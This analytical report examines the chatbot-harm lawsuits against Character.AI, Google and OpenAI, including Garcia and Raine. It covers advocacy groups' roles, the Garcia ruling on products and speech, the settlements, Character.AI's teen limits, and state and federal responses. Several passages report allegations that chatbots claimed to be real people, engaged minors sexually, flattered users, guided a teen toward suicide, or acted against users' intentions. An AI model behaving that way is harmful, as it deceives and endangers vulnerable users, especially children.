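CHT began publicising both cases almost as soon as the lawyers filed them. Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), a podcast episode that included an interview with Garcia, appeared two days after the date on her complaint. Center for Humane Technology's *How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death* (2025) came out on the day the Raines sued. CHT has also publicly corrected one of the lawyers. After Jain appeared on the podcast, CHT posted two corrections in Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots?* (2024). One noted that Section 230 has exceptions, because Jain had described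 it as full immunity.

The groups handled press work jointly. The announcements of Garcia, the Texas suit and Raine all list the same contact for interview requests, at the communications firm Bryson Gillette. When the judge let the Garcia case proceed in May 2025, Jain and Carlton published their reactions together.

CHT extends its older argument about social media to chatbots, saying that their makers compete for users' attention and also want the data from their conversations. CHT says the Garcia case had received more than 150 pieces of news coverage by June 2025, but a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old would have attracted reporters anyway. The evidence that other campaigners picked up CHT's argument is clearer. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI Sued for Wrongful Death, AI Super PAC Launched* repeats CHT's view of Raine under the label "legal analysis", although CHT is not a law firm.

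CHT also takes the same argument to officials. In late February 2025, a CHT staff member travelled to Brussels with Garcia and spoke after her to members of the European Commission and market surveillance authorities, which police product safety. The staff member described the typing dots, the filler words and the notifications telling users that their characters were waiting for them, and quoted a 2023 prediction by a16z, an investor in Character.AI, that companies feeding user engagement back into their models would be among the biggest winners. The prediction is useful evidence of a commercial motive, though it comes from an investor, not the company. CHT says it has also presented the case at a conference of state attorneys general and at SXSW, a festival in Texas.

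The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) counts its consulting as policy work. Its *Policy in Action* credits CHT's policy team with the technical advice on the Garcia case and presents lawsuits as another way to govern AI.

### A smaller role since Raine

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) writes that it "currently serves" as a consultant in Garcia. The page with that statement is out of date, since Law360 reported in January 2026 that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle. In its case study of Raine, CHT claims only to have advised "on the launch of the case".

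CHT's role in Raine may have ended quickly. On the day the case was filed, CHT wrote that it "is serving" as a consultant. Two weeks later, Carlton (2025) wrote in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* that she had "served as a technical expert on both cases". But she was also referring to Garcia, so the past tense alone doesn't show that CHT had left Raine. CHT probably came to Raine through TJL and had little reason to stay once TJL left.

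CHT has no documented role in the seven suits of November 2025. Neither the Tech Justice Law Project's announcement (2025) nor its case page, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), mentions CHT. The omission is probably significant, because TJL credited CHT when it announced Garcia, the Texas suit and Raine. SMVLC and TJL did retain AI experts for the November cases, but their petition doesn't name the experts. It is unclear whether CHT has advised on any of the 2026 suits.

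The November suits still rely on much the same features as CHT's analysis of Raine. TJL had also worked on Raine, so it could have reused the argument without further help from CHT.

### Can a campaigner also be an expert?

In federal court, where Garcia sued, a consulting expert advises one side's lawyers without testifying. The other side can't demand the consultant's opinions except in unusual circumstances. An expert hired to testify has to provide a written report of their opinions and the basis for them, and disclose their pay and recent publications. Opposing lawyers can question the expert under oath, and the judge can exclude testimony that doesn't rest on reliable methods. California's state courts, where the ChatGPT cases are, have their own rules but make a similar distinction between consulting and testifying experts.

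All the work CHT describes is consulting, though Carlton's phrase "technical expert" could suggest testimony. It is unclear whether the lawyers ever planned to call anyone from CHT as a witness.

A defence lawyer could object that CHT has too much at stake to ever find the product safe. CHT advises lawyers who argue that human-like design is a defect, and its *Preserving What Makes Us Human* calls for a ban on dangerous and deceptive forms of that design. CHT also backs a bill that would put liability on AI companies, as it explains in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*.

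This objection has little force against a consultant, because nobody presents a consultant to the court as neutral and the jury normally never hears from one. To prove the same points at trial, the plaintiffs would need testifying experts, who would face questioning and the judge's scrutiny.

It would be different if Carlton testified. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the announcement of the Raine suit, she called Adam's death "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance above all else". She said this before OpenAI had answered the complaint, and its lawyers would certainly read the sentence to a jury. The publicity could also reduce the plaintiffs' privacy. Jain and Carlton discussed the Character.AI tests on a public podcast, and the lawyers relied on testing in the complaint, so the defence would have good grounds to ask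 for the full records.

The objection is stronger outside court. CHT's podcast and articles on Raine carry a notice that CHT doesn't speak for the family or the legal team. The notice is proper, but it doesn't make CHT an independent source. A reporter who quotes the complaint and then asks CHT for comment has heard from the same side twice. Futurism sensibly told its readers that CHT was advising on the lawsuit.

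## What the partners want and what the cases have produced

The three organisations all want more than compensation for their clients, but their goals differ somewhat. SMVLC wants companies to pay for the injuries their products cause, so that safer design becomes the cheaper choice. TJL wants courts to apply existing law to harm done through software. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* argues that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous in a person should not become immune because a program carries it out. CHT wants to change the incentives of the race to build AI, which it blames for companies releasing products before they are safe.

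The difference matters most when a defendant offers to settle. A large payment serves SMVLC's aim even if the terms stay secret, because the company still has to pay. It does less for TJL, which needs judges to rule on how the law applies, and for CHT, which needs the rest of the industry to change too.

TJL also works outside its own lawsuits. In January 2025 it joined two advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, in a complaint about the AI companion app Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They alleged that the app's maker marketed it deceptively and encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, and whether it acted on this one is unclear. TJL also publishes a litigation tracker and monthly roundups of technology cases.

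### What a court could order

TJL's most detailed statement of what it wants is the May 2026 paper *Designing Technology Remedies*. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements to work out what judges should require of social media and chatbot companies. Four of the eight authors work at TJL, and the others work at research centres at Georgetown University and the University of Southern California.

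They argue that damages alone rarely change a company that can pay them out of its profits, and cite tobacco, pharmaceuticals and e-cigarettes as examples. They are less hopeful about damages than SMVLC is, and want courts to combine payments with injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something.

The main proposals would change the product. A court would ban the features that contributed to the harm in a particular case. If banning them for everyone went too far, the company would have to turn them off by default, since most people never change default settings. For chatbots, Chapman and colleagues want minors to get a version that doesn't mimic a human being. They also suggest limiting what a chatbot can remember within and between conversations, and banning the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising.

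Their harshest proposal is to make companies delete unlawfully collected data and the models built with it, though they concede that it is technically hard to confirm the deletion. An FTC settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms it had built with them. For a chatbot company, the equivalent could be destroying a model trained on children's conversations, which might hurt the company more than any damages award.

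They expect less from tools that users have to operate themselves, such as parental controls and time limits, because few people use them. Companies would therefore have to show that a control reduces the harm, not just that it exists.

Other proposals deal with management. A senior compliance officer would be accountable for the whole order, and an independent monitor would audit the company. Staff bonuses could no longer reward the behaviour that caused the harm. Opioid settlements have already ended pay schemes tied to sales volume. Another proposal is to run experiments in which a company withholds new features from some users, so that researchers can compare them with everyone else.

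They reject two familiar remedies, staff training and consent prompts. Training has not been shown to improve design, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. They take no position on removing end-to-end encryption from private messages, because they could not agree.

Most of their examples show that a court or regulator has imposed a remedy before, but not that the remedy worked. Many also come from the FTC or state attorneys general, who have more leverage than a single family. AEI, a think tank critical of Garcia's case, noted that she did ask for an order changing how Character.AI's chatbots work. But a defendant can offer a family more money instead. The proposals are probably more useful to states than to TJL's clients.

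### The ruling in Garcia

The first ruling in the chatbot cases came on 21 May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell Setzer's death. Garcia later attached the order to her Senate testimony.

All the defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment barred every claim. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app and had only invested in Character.AI and provided services to it. The founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them. According to the Free Speech Center, the developers' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

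Conway let these claims proceed:

- strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn
- wrongful death
- deceptive trade practices
- unjust enrichment, over the subscription fees and data that Sewell provided
- negligence per se, based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16

She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. She also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, but left Garcia free to sue it again. The founders stayed in the case but could renew their objection after 90 days.

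Some of the claims survived only narrowly. Conway complained that both sides had offered little more than conclusions on negligence per se. Her ruling on deceptive practices relied on the allegation that Sewell believed the characters were real. She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences, so the plaintiffs' tests of those bots supported this claim less than their publicity might suggest.

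The case against Character.AI could have survived without the ruling on Google. Conway accepted two theories of Google's liability: that it supplied a component of a defective product, and that it knowingly helped Character.AI distribute one. The second requires actual knowledge, and Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had documented the dangers of LaMDA, the model she says the app was built on. If other judges follow this reasoning, a large company that provides a start-up with technology and specialised computing power could face liability for the start-up's chatbot.

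Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, or characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not for claims about what a character expressed. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver.

Missing age checks are clearly on the design side of that line. Human mannerisms are harder to classify because a character hesitates or claims to be a real person in words. A defendant could argue that a rule against them controls how a character speaks. This argument matters for SMVLC and TJL because much of their case depends on anthropomorphic design.

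### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Conway left the free speech question open. She ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. The company still had to show that a chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that it had not explained how the two were alike.

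Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 opinion whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. She concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News wrongly reported that she had said language models are not speech. Character.AI could have raised the defence again later in the case.

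Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision "truly historic". That is fair for a first ruling of its kind, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

Civil liberties groups worried about what would happen if chatbot output had no protection. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had signed a brief in the case, said this would allow "viewpoint based restrictions" on what people can get from chatbots. A government could, for example, order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

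Bergman replied that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. He called it "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that once a company has set rough parameters, the chatbot runs on its own.

Bergman's reply is weaker than it looks, because human choices do shape a chatbot's output. Companies train chatbots to adopt a certain tone and refuse certain requests, and SMVLC's own design claims depend on such choices. The two positions are compatible, since a company can design a machine without choosing each sentence it produces, but a defence lawyer would press the point. Bergman also doesn't answer Branum's main concern, which was the user's right to receive information, whether or not a person composed it.

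The lawsuits could still succeed even if chatbot output is protected. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in the same article that some speech has no constitutional protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution was more worried about juries. He argued that great literature also manipulates emotions, and that a jury shouldn't decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide unreasonably. His argument applies better to a published play than to a private conversation in which a chatbot responds to one child's messages.

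FIRE, a free speech organisation, wanted a higher court to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. It filed its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* in June 2025, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* it called Conway's analysis "cursory". Conway had spent about five pages on the question, mostly on gaps in the defendants' argument. The case settled before an appeals court could answer it.

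### The settlements

On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Together with Garcia's case, these are probably SMVLC's five known suits against Character.AI.

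The parties at first agreed to settle only "in principle". AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the settlements still needed final terms and court approval. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in early April. In May, Chapman and colleagues described the claims as settled, so the deal probably held, but it is unclear when the parties completed it.

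The settlement amounts are not public. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). It is unclear whether Character.AI promised any design changes.

A settlement usually gives a family money without the strain of a trial or years of appeals. It also removes the risk of losing, which was real for Garcia, whose lawyers still had to prove that the app caused her son's death.

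But no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and later plaintiffs can cite only Conway's non-binding order from the case. The public also lost the evidence a trial would have brought out. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see some of her son's last messages, because the company called them trade secrets. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother suing Character.AI asked Congress to protect families' right to bring cases "subject to public scrutiny", but a confidential settlement allows little such scrutiny.

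Nearly a week after the news broke, Character.AI and SMVLC issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. Duffy names no other party to the statement. TJL's absence may mean nothing, but Jain had been much less enthusiastic than Bergman about those steps when Character.AI announced them.

### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Character.AI's changes are the best evidence that the lawsuits influenced a company. On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such measures take more than a day to build, so the company had probably prepared them earlier, perhaps because it knew a lawsuit or press coverage was coming.

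Character.AI made a larger change a year later. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Under-18s made up about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By then the company faced several lawsuits, but it was under other pressure too. The FTC had begun examining seven chatbot companies in September, California had just passed a chatbot law, and safety campaigners had logged hundreds of harmful interactions in tests of the app.

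Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and did not mention the lawsuits. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in an interview carried by the Deccan Herald that the company would eventually have done it anyway. He also denied that the decision was a response to specific safety concerns, according to CCStartup.

The denial is weak evidence, because a company has little reason to credit the people suing it. The news reports the company cited were also partly about the lawsuits. The lawsuits probably contributed, but nobody can separate their effect from the regulators'.

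In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Bergman said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. Jain called it a "good first step" but said it did nothing for adults and left the incentives behind the design unchanged. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) reports that she also asked how the company would check ages while protecting privacy. The Kentucky Attorney General, who has sued Character.AI separately, alleges that the change was not a complete ban.

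### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

The case for influence is weaker with GPT-4o, the model that the November 2025 plaintiffs blame. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in early August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. The Raines filed the first of these suits later that month, after OpenAI had tried to drop the model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, while several lawsuits were pending. OpenAI said it did so because very few users still chose the model. The lawsuits may have made the company less willing to keep GPT-4o for its remaining fans, but the company did not say so, and AI companies routinely replace old models.

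### Congress and the states

The link is much clearer for the Senate hearing on the harm of AI chatbots on 16 September 2025, because plaintiffs testified about their own cases. Garcia asked senators to protect state product liability laws and require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. SMVLC and McKool Smith filed their three Character.AI suits the same day, probably deliberately.

Senators also had reasons for interest besides the lawsuits. Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the FTC opened its inquiry the month of the hearing. But without the suits, the hearing would have lacked some of its main witnesses. Within a month, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, the two senators Garcia addressed by name, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems.

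California's chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexual material that minors see. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and cited her son's death in support of it. This is unusually direct evidence that the death and the publicity around it influenced the law, but weaker evidence that any legal argument did. California had also been regulating social media for years and might have regulated chatbots anyway.

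The partners can claim the least credit for the lawsuits that eight states' attorneys general (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) brought against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. As Bernard and Hendrix describe them, the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Like SMVLC and TJL, the states also object to sycophancy and human-like behaviour, but they add complaints about children's data and AI agents that act against their users' intentions.

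Much of this resembles the states' earlier cases against Meta. In August, Meta had reached a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states that included changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. On 1 June, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta deal may have encouraged the attorneys general. They report no statement from any of the eight attorneys general crediting the private suits.

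The partners did have contact with attorneys general. TJL had been meeting with their offices since 2024 as part of the work on remedies, and CHT had presented the Garcia case at one of their conferences. It is unclear whether any of the eight offices took part. TJL and its co-counsel filed new suits against OpenAI on the same day as the states, but there is no evidence that they coordinated with the states.
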